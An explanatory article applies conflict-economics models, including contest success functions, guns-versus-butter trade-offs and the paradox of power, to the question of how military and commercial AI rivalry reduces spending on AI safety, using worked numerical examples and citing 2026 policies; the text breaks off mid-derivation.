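# How military rivalry crowds out investment in AI safety

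## What it means for rivalry to crowd out safety

Governments and AI companies divide limited money, computing power and staff time among making AI systems more capable, protecting themselves from rivals and making the systems safe. Crowding out is a fall in safety spending that rivalry causes. The idea comes from conflict economics, which studies how people who can both produce and fight divide their effort between the two. Since 2013 several authors have applied its models to AI.

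The US Department of War (2026) issued a strategy for artificial intelligence on 9 January. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He told officials that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which researchers usually take to mean that an AI system pursues the goals its makers intended.

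Companies make similar arguments. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company lists the measures it thinks the whole industry should take and says that it cannot commit to following them alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both named China as a reason to limit any slowdown, as The News International reported in *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026).

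Hegseth accepts some risk from the technology in order to stay ahead, while Anthropic is concerned with how much its own restraint would improve safety. The company writes that if one developer paused and the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

### Three kinds of spending, and a case that fits two

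Safety spending is money, compute or staff time that lowers the chance of an actor's own AI system causing a disaster through accident, misalignment or loss of control. Capability spending makes the actor's AI systems stronger or delivers them sooner, which improves its odds against a rival. Defence spending protects the actor from a rival's attack or theft.

Securing a model's weights is both defence and safety spending. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Guarding them counts as defence because a hostile state that stole them could wipe out years of a country's technological lead, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out. It also counts as safety because a thief could strip out the safeguards and pass the unrestricted model around, as the same agenda warns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*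 (2026), thieves would also escape the legal, reputational and commercial pressures that push legitimate developers to deploy carefully. The report lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

One of Anthropic's recommendations suggests a way to separate security spending on safety from security spending on defence. The company writes that developers under a credible shared safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. Any money a developer would still spend to keep its weights from a rival that obeyed the same safety rules protects a market position or a military lead, so it counts as defence. Guarding the know-how for training models is closer to pure defence, since a stolen method has no safeguards for a thief to remove. The research institute RAND considers this know-how harder to protect than weights because it is spread so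 widely.

### A smaller share, a smaller amount, or a shortfall

People who say that rivalry crowds out safety may mean that safety gets a smaller share of the budget, a smaller total amount, or less than it would get under a common rule. A common rule is one limit on speed, or one level of safety, that binds every competitor.

The three measures can give different results. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and puts 5 of them into safety. Six months later it has 200 units and puts in 6. The amount has grown by a fifth, but the share has fallen from 5 to 3 per cent. Suppose also that all the competing labs would have accepted an 8 per cent rule if one had been offered. Under that rule the lab would put in 16 units, 10 more than it does. Its managers can truthfully report a record amount of compute for safety, even though a critic would be right to report neglect on either of the other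 two measures.

The usual worry is about the shortfall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies matching each other's cuts until all of them invest less in safety than they would prefer and hold roughly the same relative positions as before. A shortfall is also the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody can observe the rule that would have existed without the rivalry. The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself gives a rough idea of one. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's policy recommends that every developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. In its own plan, the company promises ambitious research projects towards that level of security.

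The economist Li Gan gives a stricter benchmark in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Gan's common rule is the research share that, if every lab adopted it, would maximise their joint payoff. That payoff excludes what customers gain and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. Falling short of the rule therefore leaves the labs themselves worse off as a group. A lab that met the rule might still spend too little from the public's point of view, and so might a lab with no rivals, so low safety spending is not in itself evidence of crowding out.

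### Losing resources and losing time

Rivalry can take time away from safety work as well as money and compute, and a budget will not show the lost time. Hegseth's strategy is mostly about time. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, and he wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. An evaluation that takes three months cannot meet that deadline, however well funded it is. In remarks that Air University published in *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks".

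Gan's model shows how far apart the two losses can be. Safety researchers build up a stock of knowledge S, which multiplies the danger at every later stage by e<sup>−S</sup>. The stock grows each month by 0.086 × y(s), where s is the share of compute that goes to safety and

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05).

At the baseline share of 5 per cent, y equals 1, and a year's work cuts later danger to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Halving the share to 2.5 per cent lowers y only to about 0.85, so researchers still learn 85 per cent as much in a year, whereas halving the time halves what they learn. This difference follows from Gan's assumption that half of all learning needs no dedicated compute, which is a guess rather than a measurement. Extra time also helps only if somebody learns from it; otherwise, a slower race would just lengthen the world's exposure to the models already in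 use.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that wars in which great powers do not fight each other bring resource scarcity and time pressure at once, and that both favour hasty deployment of AI.

### Why each rival may choose what neither wants

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one goes fast, it wins 80 per cent of the time. Each lab that goes fast creates an independent 20 per cent chance of a disaster that destroys the prize for both. The table gives each lab's expected payoff, with the row lab's first.

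| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| **Lab is fast** | 64, 16 | 32, 32 |

The 64, for instance, is an 80 per cent chance of winning times an 80 per cent chance of no disaster, times 100. Going fast yields 64 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 32 instead of 16 against a fast one. Each lab therefore goes fast whatever it expects of the other, and both end up with 32 when they could have had 50 by being careful.

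The outcome in which both go fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither actor gains by changing its own choice alone. This can be true even if the outcome is bad and both actors dislike it. A lab that understands the problem and regrets it still loses by being the only one to slow down.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses an experimental game of this type, adopted from Domingos and Han. Two companies choose Safe or Unsafe in each round of a race that lasts nine rounds on average. Safe moves a company forward by 1 and Unsafe by 1.5, and Unsafe earns more in that round whatever the rival does. A company that chooses Unsafe risks losing everything it has earned, but only at the end of the race.

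### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting crowding out rests on four claims:

1. Safety and capability draw on the same scarce inputs.
2. A threat from a rival raises the return on capability spending more than the return on safety spending.
3. Part of the benefit of safety goes to others.
4. No one can enforce a bargain between the rivals.

Gan models a lab's compute as a fixed budget, i + x + s = 1, where i is the share that serves customers, x the share for capability research and s the share for safety research. If x rises, i or s must fall, but the equation does not determine which. Gan holds s fixed, so in his model a racing lab takes the extra compute for capability research from its customers. A real lab may also raise money to buy more compute. Internal records of chips and staff would help show whether racing reduces safety research, especially records from around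 a sudden change. If a lab moves chips into training after a rival's release, for example, the records could show whether safety teams lost chips or customers faced tighter limits. Engineering evidence also matters, because the argument in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* depends on alignment requiring a meaningful sacrifice of performance or compute. The paper calls for tests of that assumption and allows that it may be false.

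An actor that divides its budget well gets the same return from the last dollar in every use, so a threat changes the division only if it moves those returns by different amounts. The result in the table depends on the 80 per cent chance that a fast lab beats a careful one. If that chance is 55 per cent, a lab that goes fast against a careful rival gets 44 instead of 50, and a lab that stays careful against a fast rival gets 36 instead of 32, so both stay careful. (Conflict economists call the formula linking effort to the odds of winning the contest success function.) Hegseth evidently believes the faster side's chance is high. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes his whole strategy as resting on the premise that the side which learns and fields fastest wins. Anthropic's argument concerns the return on caution, which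 it says is lower for one developer when the others carry on.

Testing this claim requires varying the threat while holding everything else constant, which laboratory experiments can do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Outside the laboratory, the nearest substitute is to find an event that changed the threat for reasons unrelated to safety and see how budgets changed afterwards. Decision-makers respond to the threat they perceive, and they may be wrong about it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but American budgets could still respond as if it were.

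In economics, an externality is harm that an actor causes but does not bear. A hazard externality is the part of the disaster risk that one lab's speed puts on others. When one lab in the table goes fast against a careful rival, the possible disaster lowers its own expected payoff by 16 and its rival's by 4. The fast lab ignores the 4, along with the losses of everyone who has no stake in either lab. The dilemma would exist even without this externality. If a disaster ruined only the lab that caused it, along with any prize that lab had won, two fast labs would expect 40 each, still less than the 50 that two careful labs expect, and each would still gain by going fast. The externality makes the shortfall worse. Evidence on it would come from cases in which the actor's own share of the harm changes, as when a new liability law takes effect, or from comparing what labs spend to prevent failures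 that drive away their own customers with what they spend to prevent failures that would hurt everybody. An experiment could compare the Domingos and Han game, where each company risks only its own earnings, with a version in which one company's failure ruins both.

Both labs in the table would sign a contract to be careful if a court could punish the one that broke it. The evidence on enforcement therefore includes the terms of real agreements and what signatories do when those terms become hard to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

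Rivals who face each other for long enough can punish a breach themselves, so restraint may be possible without a court to enforce it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that continuously adjust their speed under a shared risk of disaster. Depending on the level of risk, the pace of safety research and the firms' patience, in equilibrium the firms either both slow down without outside enforcement or race forever. Restraint is harder to sustain in the model when capabilities are hidden, so a test of the enforcement claim must also establish how well and how soon rivals can see each other's progress.

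## Contests and the choice between arming and producing

The example of the two labs assumed that the fast lab had an 80 per cent chance of beating a careful one. Conflict economists derive such odds from what each side spends, using a contest success function. In a contest, each side's inputs work against the other's, whereas inputs to ordinary production, such as labour and machines in a factory, work together. The output of a contest is a probability of winning. Economists call spending on the contest "guns" and write it G, though Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applies the same formulas to lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns.

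### Ratios and differences

Most authors use the ratio form. If two sides spend G₁ and G₂, side 1 wins with probability

p₁ = G₁<sup>m</sup> / (G₁<sup>m</sup> + G₂<sup>m</sup>).

Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so a side that spends 20 against 10 has the same odds as one that spends 200 against 100. The exponent m measures the contest's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A side that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1 and 80 per cent if m is 2. As m falls towards zero, each side's chance of winning approaches 50 per cent. As m grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win, which Frederick Lanchester assumed in his equations of battle during the First World War.

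The main alternative is the logit form:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e<sup>κ(G₂ − G₁)</sup>).

Here only the difference in spending matters, so a lead of 10 gives the same chance of winning whether the rival spends 10 or 1,000. Decisiveness is now measured by κ (kappa). If κ is 0.04, a side with a lead of 10 wins 60 per cent of the time, and one with a lead of 50 wins 88 per cent. Unlike m, κ depends on the units, so switching from dollars to thousands of dollars requires multiplying κ by a thousand.

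Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, explain how both the ratio and logit forms can arise from luck. Suppose each side's performance is its spending multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. With a suitable distribution of luck, the result is the ratio form. If luck adds to spending instead of multiplying it, the result is the logit form. In both cases, decisiveness is high when luck plays a small part. They also report a derivation by Fu and Lu that resembles research more than battle. Spending buys independent attempts, each side enters its best one, and the odds again follow the ratio form.

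The two forms differ most when one side spends nothing. Under the ratio form, that side loses everything to any rival that spends anything. Under the logit form, it keeps some chance of winning, 12 per cent against a rival that spends 50 when κ is 0.04. Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited an open battlefield with full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He preferred the logit form where the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. A lab that left the race to the frontier but could keep selling its older models would be closer to the logit case.

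### A contest for a fixed prize

The simplest model has two identical sides and a prize whose size they cannot change. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, solve it for the ratio form. Each side pays for its guns whether or not it wins, so with a total prize of 200, side 1 expects

200p₁ − G₁.

It goes on buying guns until the last unit adds exactly 1 to its expected winnings. Under the ratio form, one more unit raises p₁ by m × p₁p₂ / G₁, where p₂ is the rival's chance. Two identical sides end up spending the same amount G, so each has an even chance and p₁p₂ is a quarter. The condition becomes

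200 × m / (4G) = 1, and therefore G = 50m.

At m = 1, each side spends 50 and has expected winnings of 100, which leaves it with 50 on average. At m = 0.5, each spends 25 and is left with 75 on average. In both cases each side has an even chance of winning, just as it would if neither had spent anything. An enforceable agreement to split the prize would have given each side 100.

At m = 1, neither side can improve on 50 by acting alone. If its rival stayed at 50, a side that cut its guns to 25 would be left with 42, and one that raised them to 75 would be left with 45.

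Mutual disarmament is never an equilibrium under the ratio form, because if both sides spend nothing, either can raise its chance of winning from a half to one by spending a cent. The logit form has no such jump. In Hirshleifer's example, κ is 0.04 and the prize is 100, so the first unit of guns adds exactly 1 to expected winnings. That only covers its cost, so both sides stay at zero and expect 50 each. In general, both sides stay unarmed if κ times the prize is no more than 4.

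In his second example, one side values the prize at 400 and spends 66, while the other values it at 100 and spends nothing. The second side has given up the fight but still has a 7 per cent chance of the prize, and it would have to spend more to match its rival than it could gain by doing so. An author who chooses the ratio form therefore rules out both peace and surrender before the analysis begins, and many papers use that form because it is easy to work with.

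The size of m raises a similar problem. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2026), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, note that theorists typically assume m is at most 1 to ensure that an equilibrium without randomised choices exists. In the fixed-prize contest, the formula G = 50m implies that the two sides together spend the entire 200 at m = 2. Above that, each side would rather drop out, so the formula no longer holds. If a slight lead in AI would settle the outcome, then m is high, possibly outside the range that the standard results cover.

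### Guns versus butter

In the fixed-prize contest, the money for guns comes from outside the model, and the prize stays the same however much the sides spend fighting over it. But a government or company has a budget, and whatever it spends on the contest it cannot spend on anything else. The economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled this choice between arming and producing in 1954, but according to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, this work had no discernible effect on the profession. Jack Hirshleifer returned to the idea in the 1980s, and Garfinkel, Skaperdas, Herschel Grossman and others developed it from about 1990.

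Each side has a budget R. It spends G on guns and turns the remaining R − G into butter, which stands for everything people can consume. All the butter goes into a common pot, and the winner of the contest takes the pot. Writing B for the pot, side 1 expects p₁B, where

B = R₁ + R₂ − G₁ − G₂.

One more gun raises side 1's chance of winning by m × p₁p₂ / G₁, as before, and the gain is that amount times B. The gun also costs a unit of butter. Side 1 would have enjoyed that butter only if it won, so the expected cost is p₁. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

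m × p₁p₂B / G₁ = p₁, or G₁ = m × p₂B.

The same reasoning for side 2 gives G₂ = m × p₁B. Dividing one equation by the other,

G₁ / G₂ = p₂ / p₁ = (G₂ / G₁)<sup>m</sup>,

which can hold only if G₁ and G₂ are equal. Each side therefore wins half the time, and G = mB/2. With equal budgets the pot is 2(R − G), so G = m(R − G), and

G = mR / (m + 1).

With budgets of 100 and m = 1, each side spends 50 on guns and 50 on butter. The pot is 100 and each side expects to get 50. Without the contest, each would have kept 100. At m = 0.5, each side spends 33 on guns and expects 67. At m = 3, each spends 75 and expects 25. This model has an equilibrium at any level of decisiveness, because the pot shrinks as the sides arm, which makes fighting over it less attractive.

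These results hold even if nobody fights. Two rivals may arm, negotiate, and divide the pot according to the odds each would have had in a war. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, calls this a "cold" war as opposed to a "hot" one. If neither side minds risk, the two kinds of war give the same expected payoffs. Fighting usually destroys part of the pot, however, which gives both sides a reason to settle. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the prospect of destruction does not change how much rivals arm when they expect to divide the pot by the odds. It shrinks the gain from a gun and the cost of a gun in the same proportion, so they still balance at the same point. The model can therefore describe AI companies or states that compete for years without attacking each other. Here, guns would represent both capability and defence spending. The model does not yet include safety spending as a separate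 category.

### A richer rival and the paradox of power

The step that made G₁ equal to G₂ did not assume equal budgets, so if the budgets differ, the two sides still buy equal quantities of guns. Each buys m / (m + 1) times the average budget.

Suppose m = 1 and the rival's budget rises from 100 to 140 while the smaller side's stays at 100. The average budget is now 120, so each side spends 60 on arms. The smaller side produces 40, down from 50, and the rival produces 80. The pot is 120, and each side expects to get 60 of it. For the smaller side, that is a fifth more than before, even though it produces a fifth less, because there is more to seize. If it had kept spending 50 on arms while the rival spent 60, it would still have expected 59, so most of the gain doesn't come from its extra arms.

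*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer 1991) gave this tendency its name. Poorer contenders often gain on richer ones, rather than falling further behind as one might expect, because they have reason to commit a larger share of their resources to the struggle. In the example, the smaller side spends 60 per cent of its budget on guns and the larger side 43 per cent. They end up with equal incomes, although the larger side began with 40 per cent more.

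The equality holds only if the smaller side can afford as many guns as its rival. At m = 1, it cannot if the rival is more than three times as rich. With budgets of 100 and 400, the smaller side spends all 100 on guns and expects to end up with 124, while the larger side buys 124 guns and expects 153. The larger side's advantage is much smaller than its budget would suggest. At m = 4, the equality fails when one side is more than one and a half times as rich as the other. This fits Hirshleifer's finding that the richer side improves its relative position only if the contest is decisive enough.

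Garfinkel and Skaperdas add that equal arming assumes that neither side minds risk and that the two sides' products are interchangeable. If either assumption fails, the side with the larger budget generally has better odds. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith studied the question in the laboratory in a later chapter also titled *The Paradox of Power*.

### What counts as a threat

An external threat is anything about a rival that makes losing to it more likely or more costly. The cost of losing is how much worse a side fares if its rival wins than if it wins itself. In the guns-versus-butter model, that cost is the whole pot, since the loser gets nothing. When the rival's budget rose to 140, the odds stayed even and the cost of losing rose from 100 to 120. The threat therefore grew by this definition, and the smaller side responded by arming more. But the smaller side also became better off, so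 the definition doesn't match what people usually mean when they call a rival's growth threatening.

Other changes also lead a side to arm more, and they affect its welfare quite differently. The table shows the results for side 1 when one thing at a time changes from a baseline where each side has a budget of 100 and m = 1.

| Change | Side 1's guns | Side 1's butter | Chance of winning | Pot | Side 1's expected payoff |
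|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Rival's budget rises to 140 | 60 | 40 | 50% | 120 | 60 |
| Decisiveness m rises to 2 | 67 | 33 | 50% | 67 | 33 |
| Rival gains a built-in advantage | 67 | 33 | 33% | 100 | 33 |
| A third rival with a budget of 100 joins | 67 | 33 | 33% | 100 | 33 |

The built-in advantage uses a version of the ratio form that Skaperdas and Vaidya set out, in which each side's guns carry a weight:

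p₁ = ψG₁<sup>m</sup> / (ψG₁<sup>m</sup> + (1 − ψ)G₂<sup>m</sup>).

The weight ψ (psi) can stand for better military technology or favourable geography. In the table it is 0.2, so the rival would win 80 per cent of the time if both sides had the same number of guns. Side 1 responds by buying twice as many guns as the rival, 67 against 33, which raises its chance of winning to a third. The favoured side arms less because it expects to win the pot, and each gun it buys makes the pot smaller.

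The last three changes look the same in side 1's budget, since each raises guns from 50 to 67 and leaves side 1 with 33. They would call for different remedies, however. Side 1 might try to catch up with a rival's better technology, but that would not address a rise in m, which affects both sides alike.

Even the direction of the response depends on the model. In the fixed-prize contest with a prize of 200 and m = 1, a third rival reduces each side's spending from 50 to 44 but raises the total from 100 to 133. Hausken, in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, points to the underlying difference: a newcomer to the guns-versus-butter model brings its own output and enlarges the prize, while a newcomer to a fixed-prize contest only adds a claimant. The claim that a greater threat leads to more arming is therefore ambiguous without a statement of what changed and where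 the prize comes from.

### When one side is more productive

Budgets are one way for rivals to differ. Another is how much butter they can make from a unit of resources. Suppose side 1 makes 4 units of butter from each unit and side 2 makes 1, both have budgets of 100, and m = 1. A gun now costs side 1 four units of butter and side 2 only one. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the ratio of guns is then

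G₂ / G₁ = (productivity of side 1 / productivity of side 2)<sup>1/(m+1)</sup>,

which here is the square root of 4. Side 1 buys 42 guns and side 2 buys 83. Side 1 makes 233 of the 250 units in the pot, but it wins only a third of the time, so it expects 83 while its rival expects 167. If both had a productivity of 1, each would expect 50. Side 1's better technology has raised its own payoff by 33 and its rival's by 117.

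Skaperdas sees this pattern in the invasions from Central Asia, in which poor peoples who were good at war conquered richer settled states. He mentions Gonzalez's finding that under some conditions a country would consume less after adopting a better technology, and so would refuse it even for free. He also warns against taking literally the result that the less productive side is more powerful. Under other assumptions about production it need not be, although higher productivity still tends to reduce a side's power.

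A further assumption, that side 1 became better at producing butter but not guns, matters more for AI. A technology that made side 1 four times as good at both would be equivalent to quadrupling its budget, and side 1 would have the better odds, as in the case of 400 against 100. AI that is equally useful to customers and soldiers looks more like this second case, so the productive side's handicap may not apply to it.

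### Weapons and fortifications

In the models so far, actors use guns both to take a rival's butter and to protect their own. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares*, separate these uses by having actors divide resources among production, offensive weapons and fortifications. This makes possible what they call a nonaggressive equilibrium, in which nobody spends anything on offensive weapons and everyone's property is fully secure.

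A simplified case with one defender and one attacker shows how that can happen. The defender owns property worth 100 and spends h on fortifications. The attacker sees them and then spends g on weapons, which lets it seize a share

θg / (h + θg)

of the property. The number θ (theta) measures how effective weapons are against fortifications. The attacker's first unit of weapons gains it 100θ / h, so if h is at least 100θ, attacking does not pay.

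If θ is 0.25, the defender can fully secure the property by spending 25 on fortifications. The attacker then buys no weapons, and the defender is left with 75. If θ is 1, full security would cost 100, the property's entire value, so the defender does best to spend 25 and accept an attack. The attacker also spends 25 and seizes half the property, which leaves the defender with 25 after defence spending. The defender spends the same amount in both cases, so defence spending alone does not show whether it is safe.

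Fortification can slow growth even when it prevents attack. *Predation and Accumulation*, a companion paper by Grossman and Kim (1995), models a family of producers and a family of predators over generations. Generations of producers that deter all attacks accumulate productive capital more slowly than earlier generations that tolerate some predation. Fortifications may also make peace credible. In later work on territorial disputes, Grossman asks why peaceful settlements rarely leave the border unfortified. He starts from the premise that a settlement lasts only if each side can believe the other's promise not to attack.

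In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model of two states and some historical examples to argue that a greater advantage for the attacker leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. Changes that favour defence are therefore not always good for everybody.

### Output that a rival cannot seize

In the guns-versus-butter model, both sides spend half their resources on arms when m = 1. Few states come near that in peacetime, perhaps partly because an enemy could not seize most of what a country produces. Caruso (2012), in *Differentials in Property Rights in a Two-Sector Economy*, adds a third use of resources, called ice-cream, which stands for production that is safe from seizure. Each extra unit of resources put into ice-cream yields less than the one before, while butter has constant returns.

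A unit of butter is worth only half a unit to the side that makes it, because the rival wins the pooled butter half the time. Each side therefore makes ice-cream until the last unit of resources put into it yields half a unit, and divides the rest between guns and butter. Caruso sets m at 1, so each side puts into guns a quarter of the joint budget left after both have made their ice-cream.

For example, suppose that I units of resources produce 6√I units of ice-cream. (Caruso uses a plain power of I; the 6 only scales the example to budgets of 100.) The last unit of resources then yields 3/√I units of ice-cream, which equals one half when I is 36. Each side puts 36 units into ice-cream, 32 into guns and 32 into butter. It expects 36 from the ice-cream and 32 from the contest, a total of 68, compared with 50 when a rival could seize everything.

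If the rival's budget rises to 140, as before, both sides still put 36 into ice-cream, because neither its return nor the expected value of butter has changed. Guns rise from 32 to 42 on each side, and the smaller side's butter falls from 32 to 22. The smaller side takes the extra 10 units of guns entirely from butter, which the rival can seize, and none from ice-cream, which is secure but draws on the same budget.

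The prospect of destruction also reduces arming once there is a secure alternative. If fighting would destroy a quarter of the pot, a unit of butter is worth only three eighths to its maker. Each side then puts 64 into ice-cream, and guns fall from 32 to 18. In the model without ice-cream, the prospect of destruction left arming unchanged because the sides had no secure use for their resources.

Secure production can sometimes replace arming entirely. Caruso describes a variant by Garfinkel and Skaperdas in which the safe product is "margarine", an inferior substitute for butter. Depending on the parameters, both sides make either only margarine or a mix of guns and butter. The peaceful outcome is likely when margarine is a close enough substitute for butter, given how decisive the contest is. Caruso compares Indonesia, whose governments supported farming and manufacturing, with Nigeria,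 whose governments concentrated on oil and which has had prolonged fighting in the oil-rich Niger Delta, and draws the lesson that raising the return on secure work can reduce arming without any agreement to disarm. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two countries differ in much besides their economic policies.

### Where the models are weak

In all these models, each side chooses once, from a fixed budget. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that a longer horizon can reverse the case for settling. A victory may improve the winner's position for good, while a settlement leaves the rivalry in place, so a side that cares a lot about the future may prefer to fight now. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2023) study a similar choice between two states. War stops trade between them and can be destructive, but the winner no longer needs to arm. If they stay at peace, they keep the gains from trade but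 must continue arming and renegotiating. The one-shot models leave out the value of ending the contest, which may be large for anyone who expects that whoever builds very advanced AI first will stay ahead permanently.

The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) instead models groups whose members fight each other over resources but cooperate against other groups. The paradox of power holds within groups, where less productive members have the advantage because they give up less output when they arm. It disappears between groups, because productive groups find it easier to mobilise resources against outsiders. A country with several competing AI labs is a group of this kind, so the result that rich and poor rivals arm equally may not hold in a race between countries.

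Another difficulty is how much the models assume each side knows. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011), in *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, list the standard assumptions: the players know every possible outcome and its probability, and each knows that the others know. They call these assumptions quite strong even for war. The assumptions are harder to defend in a race to build a new technology, because nobody can confidently list the possible outcomes.

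The least certain part is the contest success function, on which all the numbers depend. In 2007 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of it. By 2011, Jia and Skaperdas could cite a small literature, much of it based on a data set from T. N. Dupuy's institute of battles between 1600 and 1989. Most of those battles lasted no more than a day. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, found no consensus on whether the ratio or the logit form was more plausible. He built a more general formula that contains both as limiting cases and fitted it to battles of seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War. Such estimates concern how troops on a field turn into victory that day. They provide little evidence about how a year's budget turns into a lasting lead over a rival, and less about compute and research staff, so any value of m in a model of an AI race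 is an assumption.

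## Adding safety to the budget

In the guns-versus-butter model, rivals who spend less on guns have more to consume. To study crowding out, the model below assumes that they put whatever they do not spend on the contest into safety instead. Safety spending does not make the prize larger, but it makes the prize more likely to survive. The model is an illustration and does not come from a published paper. Its three parameters are the budget (R), the decisiveness (m) and the harm from losing (w).

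### Winning against surviving

Two identical labs each have a budget R. Lab 1 spends G₁ on capability and the remaining S₁ = R − G₁ on safety, and lab 2 does likewise. Capability spending determines the odds of winning through the ratio form. The chance q that no disaster happens is the labs' joint safety spending divided by their joint budget:

q = (S₁ + S₂) / (2R).

The winner gets a prize worth 1, and the loser keeps 1 − w. At w = 0 a lab does not care who wins, and at w = 1 the loser gets nothing. A disaster leaves both with nothing. Lab 1 therefore expects

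q × (1 − w + wp₁).

Suppose lab 1 moves one unit of money from safety to capability. Its chance of winning rises by m × p₁p₂ / G₁, as in the earlier models. Winning instead of losing is worth w, but only if no disaster happens, so the gain is qw times that increase. The move also lowers the chance of survival by 1/(2R), and the lab loses that fraction of everything it would have expected after surviving. At the best split the gain equals the cost:

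qwm × p₁p₂ / G₁ = (1 − w + wp₁) / (2R).

Identical labs spend the same amount G, so each wins half the time and q is (R − G)/R. The condition then simplifies to wm(R − G) = (2 − w)G, which gives the share of the budget that goes to capability:

G/R = wm / (2 − w + wm).

At w = 1 the share is m/(m + 1), the same share that Garfinkel and Skaperdas derive for guns in guns versus butter, because safety, like butter, is then worth something only to the winner. The formula holds for any m up to 1. At higher values, a lab may prefer to give up the race and put its whole budget into safety. With w at 0.5, for example, this happens once m passes 3, and the lab takes the loser's half of the prize.

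At m = 1 the capability share is w/2. If the loser forfeits half the prize, each lab puts 25 per cent of its budget into capability and 75 per cent into safety. If the loser forfeits the whole prize, the split is 50–50 and the chance of survival falls from 75 to 50 per cent, though each lab still wins half the time. Making the contest less decisive reduces the capability share, which at w = 1 falls from a half to a third when m drops from 1 to 0.5.

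### When the budget grows too

Budgets often grow when the threat does. If w rises from 0.5 to 1 while each lab's budget grows from 100 to 180, the safety share still falls from 75 to 50 per cent, but each lab's safety spending rises from 75 to 90.

Whether the labs are safer depends on how the danger grows. In the illustration it grows in proportion to the budgets, so the chance of survival depends only on the share spent on safety and falls to 50 per cent. If complete safety instead takes a fixed 200 units of joint spending, the labs choose the same shares, because the 200 replaces 2R on both sides of the condition and cancels. But the chance of survival then rises from 75 to 90 per cent.

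The closest published model makes this question a parameter. In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, players buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, and performance sets the odds through the ratio form with m = 1. A player's odds of not causing a disaster are

s = A × X<sup>α</sup> / p<sup>θ</sup>,

where X is the compute it spends on safety and p is the performance of its system, which grows with the power β of the compute spent on that. A is a constant. The exponent θ (theta) measures how much harder a stronger system is to make safe. If a player doubles its compute and keeps the same split, s changes by a factor of 2<sup>α − θβ</sup>. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19 per cent if θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29 per cent if θ is 2. Jensen and colleagues vary θ and do not estimate it. They point to some benchmarks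 on which safety improves with compute in this way, but note that researchers have studied this far less than the growth of performance.

### What a common rule would require

If the two labs in the illustration could bind themselves to a common rule, they would put everything into safety. Each would still win half the time, survival would be certain, and at w = 1 each lab's expected payoff would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. In the growing-budget example, safety spending rises, but it falls further short of this rule, by 90 units per lab instead of 25.

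The rule of no capability spending is not a recommendation, because it follows only if capability has no use except winning, as in the illustration. In reality, stronger systems also do useful work, which makes the prize larger. If the prize is worth 1 when the labs spend nothing on capability and rises evenly to 3 when they spend everything on it, the best common rule puts 25 per cent of each budget into capability. Without a rule, at m = 1 and w = 1, the labs put in 61 per cent. The rivalry still causes a shortfall in safety, but comparing the labs with perfect safety would overstate it by about two thirds.

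The illustration is also too pessimistic in one respect. At w = 1, a lab regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, which is hard to believe if the disaster might kill everyone. Let a disaster cost each lab D on top of the lost prize. The capability share becomes

wm / (2 − w + 2D + wm).

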